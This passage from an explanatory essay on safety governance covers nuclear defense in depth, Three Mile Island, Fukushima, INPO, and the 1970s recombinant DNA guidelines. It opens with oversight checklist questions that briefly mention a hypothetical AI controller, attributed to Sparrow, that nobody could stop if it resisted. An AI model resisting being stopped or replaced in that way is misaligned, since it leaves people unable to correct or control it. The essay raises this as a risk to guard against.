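- Does a public rule say what the controller may do, and leave everything else alone? The 1946 Authority would have run the uranium mines but not the hospitals that used radioactive tracers.
- Does the controller have to give reasons that the people affected, or experts they trust, can check?
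- Can those people appeal to somebody whom the controller neither appoints nor pays?
- Could they still stop or replace the controller if it resisted? Countries could have stopped the Authority, which had no army and whose plants would have stood on their soil. Nobody could stop the AI that Sparrow describes.
- Do the checks rely on different people and different information, so that one failure does not disable all of them?
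- Do emergency powers end on a set date unless someone other than the controller renews them?

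## Nuclear reactors and layered safeguards

After the Baruch Plan failed, power companies in several countries built reactors under national licenses rather than international ownership. Engineers placed several safeguards in a row between the radioactive fuel and people outside the plant. In the United States, they did this before any power reactor had hurt the public, so basic rules did not lag behind the first reactors. Safeguards later failed in ways that some engineers had predicted.

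The idea of defense in depth comes from the military. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traces its use of the term to the wartime reactors at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium. Engineers there feared a sudden release of radiation, so they planned several "lines of defense", including trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. According to a 1957 government report quoted in NRC (2016), even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner et al., 2016) points out that regulators have not always defined the term in the same way, but most versions include the same basic layers.

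### The layers of a power reactor

A reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water, which makes steam to drive a turbine. The fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat after operators stop the chain reaction. This decay heat is about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown and about 1 percent a few hours later. In a large reactor, that 1 percent is about 28 megawatts, enough to boil away some 44 metric tons of water an hour, so operators have to keep cooling the reactor long after they turn it off.

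| Layer | What it is | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Hard ceramic pellets of uranium oxide | Most radioactive fragments, which stay inside the solid |
| Cladding | A thin, sealed metal tube around the pellets | Gases and iodine that seep out of the pellets |
| Vessel and pipes | A thick steel vessel around the core, and the pipes that carry its cooling water | Anything that leaks from the cladding into the water |
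| Containment | A gas-tight building, often of steel-lined reinforced concrete | Steam and radioactive material from a broken pipe or vessel |
| Emergency cooling | Extra pumps and tanks that inject water | Overheating, which would destroy the fuel and cladding |
| Backup power | Diesel generators and batteries | The loss of pumps and instruments when the power grid fails |
| Emergency plans | Warnings, shelter, evacuation and iodide pills | Harm to people after radioactive material escapes |

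The fuel, cladding, vessel and containment are physical barriers, and the cooling and power systems keep them intact. A long loss of cooling can therefore threaten all four in turn: the cladding breaks down, the fuel melts, the molten fuel damages the vessel, and steam and hydrogen build up pressure in the containment.

Some barriers are also thinner than they look on a diagram. In the most common type of reactor, hot water from the core flows through thousands of tubes in a steam generator, and the walls of those tubes are part of the containment boundary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Containment Failure* compares the thick concrete walls with the metal tube walls, which are about as thick as a dime. Radioactive water from a broken tube can bypass the concrete.

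### The arithmetic of shared failures

The one-in-a-million figure for three safeguards holds only if they fail independently. Engineers correct it for shared causes with the beta factor model. Let Q be the chance that any one safeguard fails when it is needed, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures that come from a cause that disables every safeguard at once. The chance that all three fail is then

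P = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that the safeguards all fail for separate reasons. If Q is 0.01 and β is 0.05, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The total is about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the figure for independent safeguards.

| Safeguards, each failing once in 100 emergencies | Chance that all fail |
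|---|---|
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three, fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two, with 5% of failures shared | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Three, with 5% of failures shared | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Four, with 5% of failures shared | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Three, with 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 9,900 |

When safeguards share a weakness, adding more of the same kind makes a reactor almost no safer. Engineers gain much more by reducing the shared weakness, so they use pumps of different designs, put them in different rooms, run them from different power sources and have different crews maintain them.

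PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide to reliability software, calls this model the most basic one available, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. A real fault might disable only two pumps out of three, and analysts of American plants mostly use more detailed models that allow for this. β is also hard to estimate, since the failures that matter most are rare. But studies of nuclear plants have repeatedly found that shared causes, not coincidences, account for most of the risk that backup systems fail together.

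### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Backup pumps should have taken over, but valves on both backup lines were closed, according to NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), and two safeguards that looked independent failed together. Operators found the closed valves and opened them after about eight minutes.

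By then a worse problem had begun. Rising pressure in the reactor's cooling system had opened a relief valve, which did the same job as a steamboat's safety valve. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve was shut, but it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Water and steam poured out for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until somebody closed a second valve behind the first.

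President Carter appointed the 12-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. *The Need for Change* (1979), its report, explains why the operators then made the accident much worse. They had no gauge that showed whether water covered the core, so they relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system that holds a cushion of steam to control the pressure. In normal operation, a high level there meant that the reactor was full. But the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so water surged up toward the opening while steam formed in the reactor below, and the gauge reading rose while the reactor was losing water.

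The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure. When the emergency pumps started automatically and the level kept rising, they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The falling pressure should have warned them, but more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and nobody could silence the unimportant ones. Some useful instruments were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind and at one point jammed.

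The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. Instead, the cladding failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods and reacted with steam to produce hundreds of kilograms of hydrogen. Some of the hydrogen burned inside the containment building and raised the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch, but the building held. When crews later removed the fuel, they found that about half the core had melted, more than the commission had thought. Some of it had flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel, which also held.

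The Three Mile Island accident released between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine, while 7.5 million stayed in the cooling system and 10.6 million in water in the containment building. Most of the radioactivity that escaped traveled through pipes from the cooling system to another building, bypassing the containment without breaking it. The roughly 2 million people living near the plant received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The Kemeny Commission cited an estimate of 0.7 additional cancer deaths, which meant about a 50 percent chance of none. It judged that the main health effect was severe but brief mental stress.

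### The warnings before the accident

Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve of the same kind stuck open, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. They were lucky that the reactor was at 9 percent power and that they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes.

An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority raised similar concerns. None of the warnings reached the operators. An NRC inspector spent five months trying to get his superiors to take up the matter, then met directly with two of the agency's commissioners one week before the accident.

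The Kemeny Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety problems and sometimes studied them, but nobody had to resolve them. It also found that regulators had mistakenly built the rules around the worst possible equipment failure, the sudden break of a huge pipe, which machines would have to handle automatically. They paid less attention to small leaks, which leave time for people to make mistakes. Yet by 1975 a large government study had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could damage a core just as badly. From the study's figures, the commission calculated that an accident like this one should have been expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had already run.

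Promotional and financial interests also played a part. The NRC had split off from an agency that promoted nuclear power, and the commission saw signs that it still favored promotion. Utilities and suppliers often had a strong financial reason not to report problems, because a report could lead to stricter rules and nobody knew which company would pay for the changes.

### Fukushima, 2011

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 meters. It later raised that figure in stages to about 6 meters. The ground around the first four reactors was 10 meters above sea level. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid. The three operating reactors shut down, and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami rose to about 14 to 15 meters at the site.

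The water wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore, the generators and switchboards in the basements, and the batteries at two of the three reactors. Some generators stood on higher floors and stayed dry, but the flood had destroyed the switchboards that connected them to the pumps, so more generators in the same basements would have made no difference. Only one of the site's 13 emergency generators could still deliver power. It was a different, air-cooled model on higher ground beside the sixth reactor, and operators used it to keep the fifth and sixth reactors safe.

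Without cooling, the cores of the three reactors melted over the next few days. Hydrogen leaked out of the containments and exploded in the buildings around them. No one died of acute radiation sickness, but about 150,000 people left their homes, and officials later attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture, many among elderly people, to the hardships of the evacuation and the years that followed. The evacuation was the last layer of protection, and it probably killed more people than the radiation did. The Kemeny Commission had suggested in 1979 that officials tended to overestimate the human harm from mass evacuations, but officials at Fukushima underestimated it.

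In 2008, TEPCO's own staff used an official earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters. Managers asked for more study instead of building defenses, and the company gave the regulator that figure only four days before the disaster. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own commission to investigate. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster and found that the company and its regulators had "deliberately postponed" decisions on safety measures, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). But in 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, after lower courts had found that they could not reasonably have predicted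 so large a wave.

Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the Diet commission described NISA's relationship with TEPCO as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the company it was supposed to control. The commission also found that TEPCO's managers had great influence over the regulators but avoided responsibility, according to a ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026). In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new authority outside the ministry.

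Regulatory capture is also a source of common-cause failure. If the company can soften the regulator's demands on a plant's design, inspections and emergency plans, these layers, which may look separate, can share the same mistaken assumption about how high a wave might be.

### INPO and mutual insurance

The Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but the government kept all five and gave the chairman more power. The NRC went further in other areas, requiring better operator training and clearer instruments, posting at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and making utilities rehearse their emergency plans.

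The Kemeny Commission doubted that rules alone could make plants safe. The existing regulations were so long and complicated that companies put their effort into complying with them and assumed that a compliant plant was safe. The commission therefore told the industry to set and police its own standards as well. The utilities had already begun to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for this purpose in 1979.

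The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. According to the commission, INPO at the time sent a team of about 20 people to each plant every two years. The team studied the plant's records for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site. Some members were INPO's own inspectors and others were on loan from rival utilities, never from the company under inspection. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and examined both the equipment and how people behaved.

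INPO then graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant the plant had to shut down. Once a year, INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. Around 40 percent of plants got a 1, and no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Executives cared about their rivals' grades because an accident anywhere could hurt them all. In the spring of 1979 the NRC had ordered other reactors of the same make as Three Mile Island's to shut down for changes. According to the industry's trade association, William Lee, a utility executive who helped found INPO, said the companies had realized that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us" (NEI, 1999). The political scientist Joseph Rees used the same idea for the title of his history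 of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

Insurance gave the utilities a financial stake in each other's safety. In 1979 a plant could buy only about $200 million of cover for damage to its own property, according to Marsh's *5 lessons from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident*, while the Kemeny Commission put the cost of the accident at $1 billion or more. In 1980 the utilities formed a jointly owned company, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to provide more cover. If 26 owners split a $1 billion loss equally, an accident at one owner's plant would cost each of them about $38 million. The company charges less to insure plants with good INPO grades, and any owner who left INPO would have to arrange equally strict inspections or risk losing its cover.

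Jack Devanney, an engineer who writes in favor of nuclear power, gives more weight to the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on compensating the public for nuclear accidents. In *Why is INPO far more effective*, he argues that the act had already made the owners insure one another, and that they realized this only after the accident. Under the 1979 rules, though, each owner owed at most $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere. The owners were probably much more afraid that the government would close their plants.

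INPO's most famous intervention shows that peer pressure could be effective but slow. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they found employees asleep on the job. The owner did too little in response, and it took an order from the NRC, the government regulator, to close the plant in 1987, more than two years after the first reports. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

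Like the steamboat inspectors of 1838, INPO gets its money from the companies it inspects. The oil spill commission notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned INPO's independence for this reason and has criticized some inspections as too lenient. Unlike a steamboat owner, a nuclear company cannot choose a friendlier inspector, and the other companies that fund INPO would suffer if it let a dangerous plant pass. But all the companies benefit from keeping bad grades out of the newspapers, and INPO does not publish them.

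### Whether plants became safer

In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91 percent, the typical number of automatic shutdowns had fallen to zero, and workers' exposure to radiation had dropped by a factor of six. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's chief executive gave these figures to the oil spill commission. The shutdown count is useful because each automatic shutdown means that something went wrong and the safeguards had to respond, but none of these figures directly measures the risk of a meltdown.

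The absence of another American accident like Three Mile Island makes it likely, but far from certain, that reactors have become safer. US reactors ran for about 400 reactor-years before the accident and have run for roughly 4,700 since. If the risk had never changed, and exactly one such accident was going to happen in the whole period, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of it falling in the first 400 reactor-years. The decline in smaller incidents therefore matters as further evidence of improvement.

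INPO's contribution to plant safety is hard to estimate because every US plant joined, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison. During the same period, the NRC changed its rules, operators gained experience, and early faults in new plants disappeared. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a push in Congress against government enforcement in the 1990s, so enforcement did not simply get stricter.

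After electricity markets opened to competition in the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at the others and found that safety improved after the sales, despite widespread fears that the new owners would cut corners. The new owners earned money only when a plant was running, so they had more reason to avoid incidents that would shut it down. INPO inspected both groups, so its inspections cannot easily explain the difference. The result suggests that owners' incentives mattered as well as inspections. However, the study covers ordinary incidents, and an owner might still neglect the risk of a rare disaster, which does not show up in a plant's yearly earnings.

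Longer government reviews may also reduce safety incidents. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that plants whose operating licenses took 1 percent longer to approve reported about 0.4 percent fewer safety incidents a month. The extra time may have let regulators catch more faults, but these plants may also have differed in other ways.

### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that improvements like these could never be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he describes systems whose parts interact in complex ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. These systems are also tightly coupled, which means one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time to step in. Small faults in such a system will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Perrow calls these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even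 if they are rare.

Perrow also thought that no organization could manage both complexity and tight coupling well. Complex problems require people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow strict central rules immediately. Adding safety devices makes the system still more complex. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power. The Understanding Society blog post *Testing the NRC* (2019) accepts much of his diagnosis but concludes more mildly that countries with so many reactors in operation need highly effective regulators.

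Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite view after studying organizations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The ships had a strict hierarchy, but when something went wrong, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. If this account is right, an organization can be both centralized and flexible, which Perrow considered impossible.

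The best numbers for this side come from the Navy's submarines. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up a program called SUBSAFE, which certifies every part that keeps water out and gives safety officials authority separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. According to the oil spill commission, no certified submarine had sunk by 2011, whereas about 16 would have been lost at the old rate. A change that large is hard to attribute to luck, though later submarines were also better in other ways, and the Navy lost one in 1968 that it had not yet certified.

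Perrow's defenders can answer that such organizations are unusual. A navy can spend far more on training than a power company, and researchers who choose organizations for their good records may mistake luck for skill. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal, whose operators had strong reasons to be reliable. He found so many close calls, documented in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), that he sided mostly with Perrow.

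The two reactor accidents do not settle the argument. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve, a misleading light and a rising gauge combined to confuse trained operators, which is the kind of interaction Perrow's theory describes. But the same combination had occurred earlier at Davis-Besse, and several engineers had understood it, so better communication could have prevented the accident. Fukushima fits the theory less well because its cause was simple. The plant stood too low, and its backups were placed together. High-reliability research explains how people can avoid such mistakes, but a company that does not want to hear bad news is unlikely to apply it.

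### When safeguards do harm

Perrow was right that a safeguard can create a new danger. In an incident from Sagan's book, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Because of a wiring fault, the alarm that sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

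Reactors have had milder versions of the same problem. The magazine Regulation (1987) reports that security checks delayed experts trying to enter Three Mile Island during the accident. It also argues that some repairs to tiny weld flaws weakened the pipes, and that brackets meant to hold a broken pipe in place could strain a sound one.

Extra safeguards can also make people careless. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 emergencies, so that both fail once in 10,000. The owner adds a third that fails one time in ten, which should reduce the risk to one in 100,000. If the crew then maintains the first two so poorly that each fails once in 25, all three will fail once in 6,250, and the plant is more dangerous than it was with two. People may grow careless even without new equipment. The Kemeny Commission found that after years without any harm to the public, a belief that the plants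 were safe enough had become a conviction. SUBSAFE's officers try to prevent such complacency by cultivating what they call chronic uneasiness.

### The price of safety rules

Some critics argue that strict nuclear rules cause deaths by making nuclear power too expensive to replace coal. *Electricity Generation and Health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated that coal, which kills mainly through air pollution, caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity in Europe, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, replacing it with coal would cause about 200 deaths a year, though modern coal plants with good filters kill fewer people.

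Shutting down nuclear plants for safety can harm health when coal plants replace them. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down two nuclear plants over safety problems. Edson Severnini's *Impacts of Nuclear Plant Shutdown on Coal-Fired Power Generation and Infant Health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s* (2017) found that coal plants made up most of the lost electricity, and that babies born where pollution increased the most weighed about 134 grams less on average.

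It is less clear how much of nuclear power's high cost comes from safety rules. Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), attribute more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision was probably meant to satisfy regulators. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explain only part of the increase. Demand for new plants had already collapsed before Three Mile Island, and utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

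A regulator who counts only a reactor's risks will sometimes be too strict, because people still need electricity when the reactor is not running. But lax rules can also lead to shutdowns if they allow an accident. By May 2012, a little over a year after the tsunami, Japan had shut down all of its reactors, including many that the water never reached, and was burning much more imported gas and oil instead.

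## Recombinant DNA, where rules came before harm

Unlike the engineers who built the first reactors, who knew that radiation could kill, the biologists who first joined DNA from different species did not know whether their work could hurt anyone. Even so, in 1974 they asked colleagues around the world to postpone the experiments that worried them most. Binding rules followed in 1976, about four years after the first successful experiment. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) reports that by 1983 researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of these DNA combinations, and none had been shown to cause harm.

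### Gene splicing and the fears about it

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues turned gene splicing into a practical tool. They used an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that many bacteria carry, inserted a piece of foreign DNA, and put the loop back into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*. Each time the bacterium divided, it copied the foreign DNA along with its own. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes has about a billion descendants after 15 hours, so one successful insertion could supply enough of a gene to study. The bacteria might also make useful proteins, such as human insulin.

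The fears came from the choice of host. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and SV40 causes tumors in hamsters. If a laboratory strain carrying tumor virus genes colonized a technician's gut, it might spread to other people. Berg had planned to put his SV40 hybrid into *E. coli* but dropped the idea after other biologists objected. Researchers could also give bacteria resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make a toxin. In "shotgun" experiments, they inserted random fragments of an animal's DNA without knowing which genes the fragments contained.

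### From a pause to binding rules

Biologists at a 1973 Gordon Conference, a small scientific meeting, voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. In July 1974 its members, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues). They asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards. One gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and the other spliced in DNA from animal viruses. Researchers apparently kept to the pause, although no law enforced it.

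The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar Conference Center in California on February 24–27, 1975. About 150 people from 15 countries attended, along with reporters. Watson now wanted to end the pause, and others worried that temporary rules would become permanent. On the third evening, lawyers pointed out that a laboratory worker who fell ill could sue. The next day most participants backed a statement that let most experiments go ahead, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk.

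The day after Asilomar, a new advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, held its first meeting. According to Singer, a biochemist who helped organize Asilomar, the committee worked intensively on the guidelines for a year and a half. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, consulted outside scientists and members of the public before he announced the final version on June 23, 1976. The guidelines banned a few experiments, and NIH also prohibited the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. All other experiments required some combination of physical and biological containment.

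### Two kinds of containment

Physical containment meant keeping organisms inside the laboratory. The guidelines set four levels, each stricter than the last.

| Level | What the laboratory needed | Example from the 1976 rules |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary precautions of a hospital microbiology laboratory | DNA from harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain steps | DNA from most plants |
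| P3 | Air that flows inward, so that the whole room works like a hood | Random DNA from mammals other than primates, in a disabled host |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves | Random DNA from primates, including people, in a disabled host |

Biological containment meant using organisms that could not live outside the laboratory. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown for decades and that had lost much of its ability to live in the gut. EK2 required a strain that researchers had deliberately weakened further, with laboratory data showing that the weakening worked. EK3 also required tests in animals and other natural settings to confirm those data.

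The guidelines let researchers use less physical containment if they used more biological containment, and vice versa. For example, they could put random primate DNA into an EK2 host in a P4 laboratory or an EK3 host in a P3 laboratory. The two kinds of containment also tended to fail for different reasons. A careless technician could carry bacteria out of a safety cabinet on a sleeve, but that would not help the bacteria survive outside the laboratory.

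### A bacterium that could not live outside

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, built the best-known disabled host and named it chi-1776 for the bicentennial of American independence. NIH approved it as an EK2 host in December 1976. Its limits were built into the organism, much as some researchers hope to build limits into an AI system's goals.

*E. coli* needs a chemical called diaminopimelic acid, or DAP, to build its cell wall. Chi-1776 could not make DAP, and human tissue does not supply it. Without DAP, a growing cell built a faulty wall and burst. The strain also needed an outside supply of thymine, a component of DNA. Ultraviolet light killed it easily, and so did bile, which is plentiful in the gut.

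A chance mutation, however, could restore an ability the bacteria had lost. Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, recommends deleting genes or disabling the same function twice. If one cell in 10 million regains a function after a single change, only about one in 100 trillion should undo two independent changes. Even so, Curtiss's first attempts failed unexpectedly because some cells that lacked DAP survived without a proper wall by making a sticky slime that held them together. He had to remove their ability to make the slime as well.

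For an EK2 host, the 1976 guidelines allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to perpetuate the foreign DNA under conditions that imitated nature. A cell counted as an escape if it survived or if it passed the DNA to a hardier bacterium before dying. To check survival, researchers could move 10 billion cells into a medium without DAP, wait, and then spread them on plates that contained everything they needed to grow. Each survivor would form a visible colony, so more than 100 colonies meant the strain had failed. Curtiss's group also fed chi-1776 to rats and found that it did not survive passing through the gut.

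The standard allowed one in 100 million bacteria to survive, but a milliliter of dense culture holds about a billion. A 10-milliliter spill could therefore leave 100 survivors, and a 10-liter spill could leave 100,000. Disabled hosts could not replace careful laboratory work, so the later guidelines required special approval for some experiments using more than 10 liters of culture.

The features that made chi-1776 safe also made it frustrating to use, because it grew slowly and died easily. Researchers in San Francisco tested the rules in early 1977 when they cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid in chi-1776, but the public learned of the episode only months later, from the journal *Science*.

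### How the rules loosened

New evidence soon suggested that the first rules were stricter than necessary. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the lab strain *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. That year, biologists also discovered that stretches of unused DNA interrupt most animal genes. Animal cells cut these stretches out of their working copies of a gene, but bacteria cannot, so a random animal gene would rarely produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

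NIH scientists then tried to cause the harm that people feared. In a P4 laboratory, they put the complete DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumors, into chi-1776. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, objected that some other forms of the spliced DNA had infected mice, so the experiments had revealed a possible new route for a virus. The results were good evidence that disabled *E. coli* carried this virus poorly, but weaker evidence about other viruses and hosts.

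| Date | Main changes | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and no rules for the safest | NIH's director, after committee advice and a public hearing |
| January 1980 | P1 laboratories for most work with K-12, and a voluntary scheme for companies | NIH's director, after committee advice |
| 1981 | Exemptions for most work with K-12 | NIH's director, then the head of its infectious disease institute, who took over decisions in June |
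| 1982 | Simpler rules and fewer advance approvals, but still mandatory for institutions with NIH money | The head of the infectious disease institute, after committee advice |

The 1978 revision took more than a year. NIH mailed 136 pages of proposals and explanations to more than 2,500 people and received 170 replies. The revision also added a procedure that let anyone propose later changes. NIH published each proposal for comment at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, and the committee voted on a recommendation. Talbot, who worked at NIH, counts a revision about every three months from then until 1982. Most research with *E. coli* K-12 is still exempt from the guidelines, according to UC San Diego's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines*.

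NIH could move this fast partly because Congress had not passed a law. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A statute could have covered private companies, but it might also have fixed the fears of 1977 in law, as the Delaney Clause did with those of 1958.

### Why the rules came early

In 1974 only a few laboratories could splice genes, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Some also depended on Cohen for his plasmid, which he shared on the condition that recipients not use it for certain risky experiments. That condition gave him a little of the power that the planners of 1946 had hoped to get from owning uranium.

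NIH paid for much of the American research and could cut off funding to a university that broke the rules. It therefore didn't need inspectors in every laboratory to make its threat credible. The other big federal funders adopted the same guidelines.

Little money was at stake at Asilomar. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledged that the new methods had no practical application yet. Investors founded Genentech, the first company built on gene splicing, in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. If the conference had taken place five years later, some participants would have owned shares in gene-splicing companies.

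The scientists were also willing to wait, and a pause set them back less if their rivals waited too. Many worried about public health, but they also had reason to fear lawsuits and stricter rules from Congress. Self-interest made the rules easier to accept, because the scientists would lose only a few months in return for being allowed to continue.

These conditions also eased the Collingridge dilemma, since NIH could set strict rules while the research was new and relax them as scientists learned more. We can't tell from one case which condition mattered most. But all of them weakened within a few years, as companies raised money and cheap methods spread, so the same people might have failed to agree in 1980.

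### Criticisms of the Asilomar approach

Critics complained that the scientists had set the rules for their own work. Molecular biologists decided what counted as a risk, and NIH both paid for the research and regulated it, the same conflict of interest that later weakened Japan's nuclear regulator. The first advisory committee consisted entirely of scientists. It asked for two lay members in 1976, and by the end of 1978 at least 6 of its 25 members had to come from fields such as law, ethics and public health. Each university's safety committee also had to include two outsiders.

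Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided a more independent check. In 1976 its city council stopped P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a citizens' board studied the question. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, started out knowing nothing about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Their verdict suggests that the scientists' terms were not simply self-serving, at least on laboratory safety. The experts were weaker on ecology. In 1983 NIH approved the first outdoor test of modified bacteria, but a federal judge blocked it because the agency had not properly studied the environmental effects.

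Another complaint is that the organizers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off Asilomar's agenda. The conference lasted four days, and a wider agenda might well have prevented any agreement. The advisory committee later took up human gene therapy and reviewed the first approved trial in 1990. Governments already had a treaty on weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975 but had no inspectors.

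The Soviet Union signed that treaty and cheated on it. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building Biopreparat, a secret weapons program that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine organization. Its scientists later made disease-causing bacteria that resisted antibiotics, which is close to the work that scientists had urged their colleagues to put off in the 1974 letter. The guidelines did reduce the chance of accidents in open laboratories, but they were never meant to disarm anyone, so the case offers little reassurance about technologies that governments want for war.

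Private companies were also free to ignore the first guidelines, which bound only NIH-supported research, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Some cities and states made the guidelines compulsory for everyone within their borders, and by 1983 about 51 companies had registered safety committees with NIH. Several asked permission before growing large tanks of bacteria that made insulin or growth hormone. Companies had good reason to cooperate, since an accident would have revived the bills in Congress. But registration was voluntary, so the register didn't show what unregistered companies were doing.

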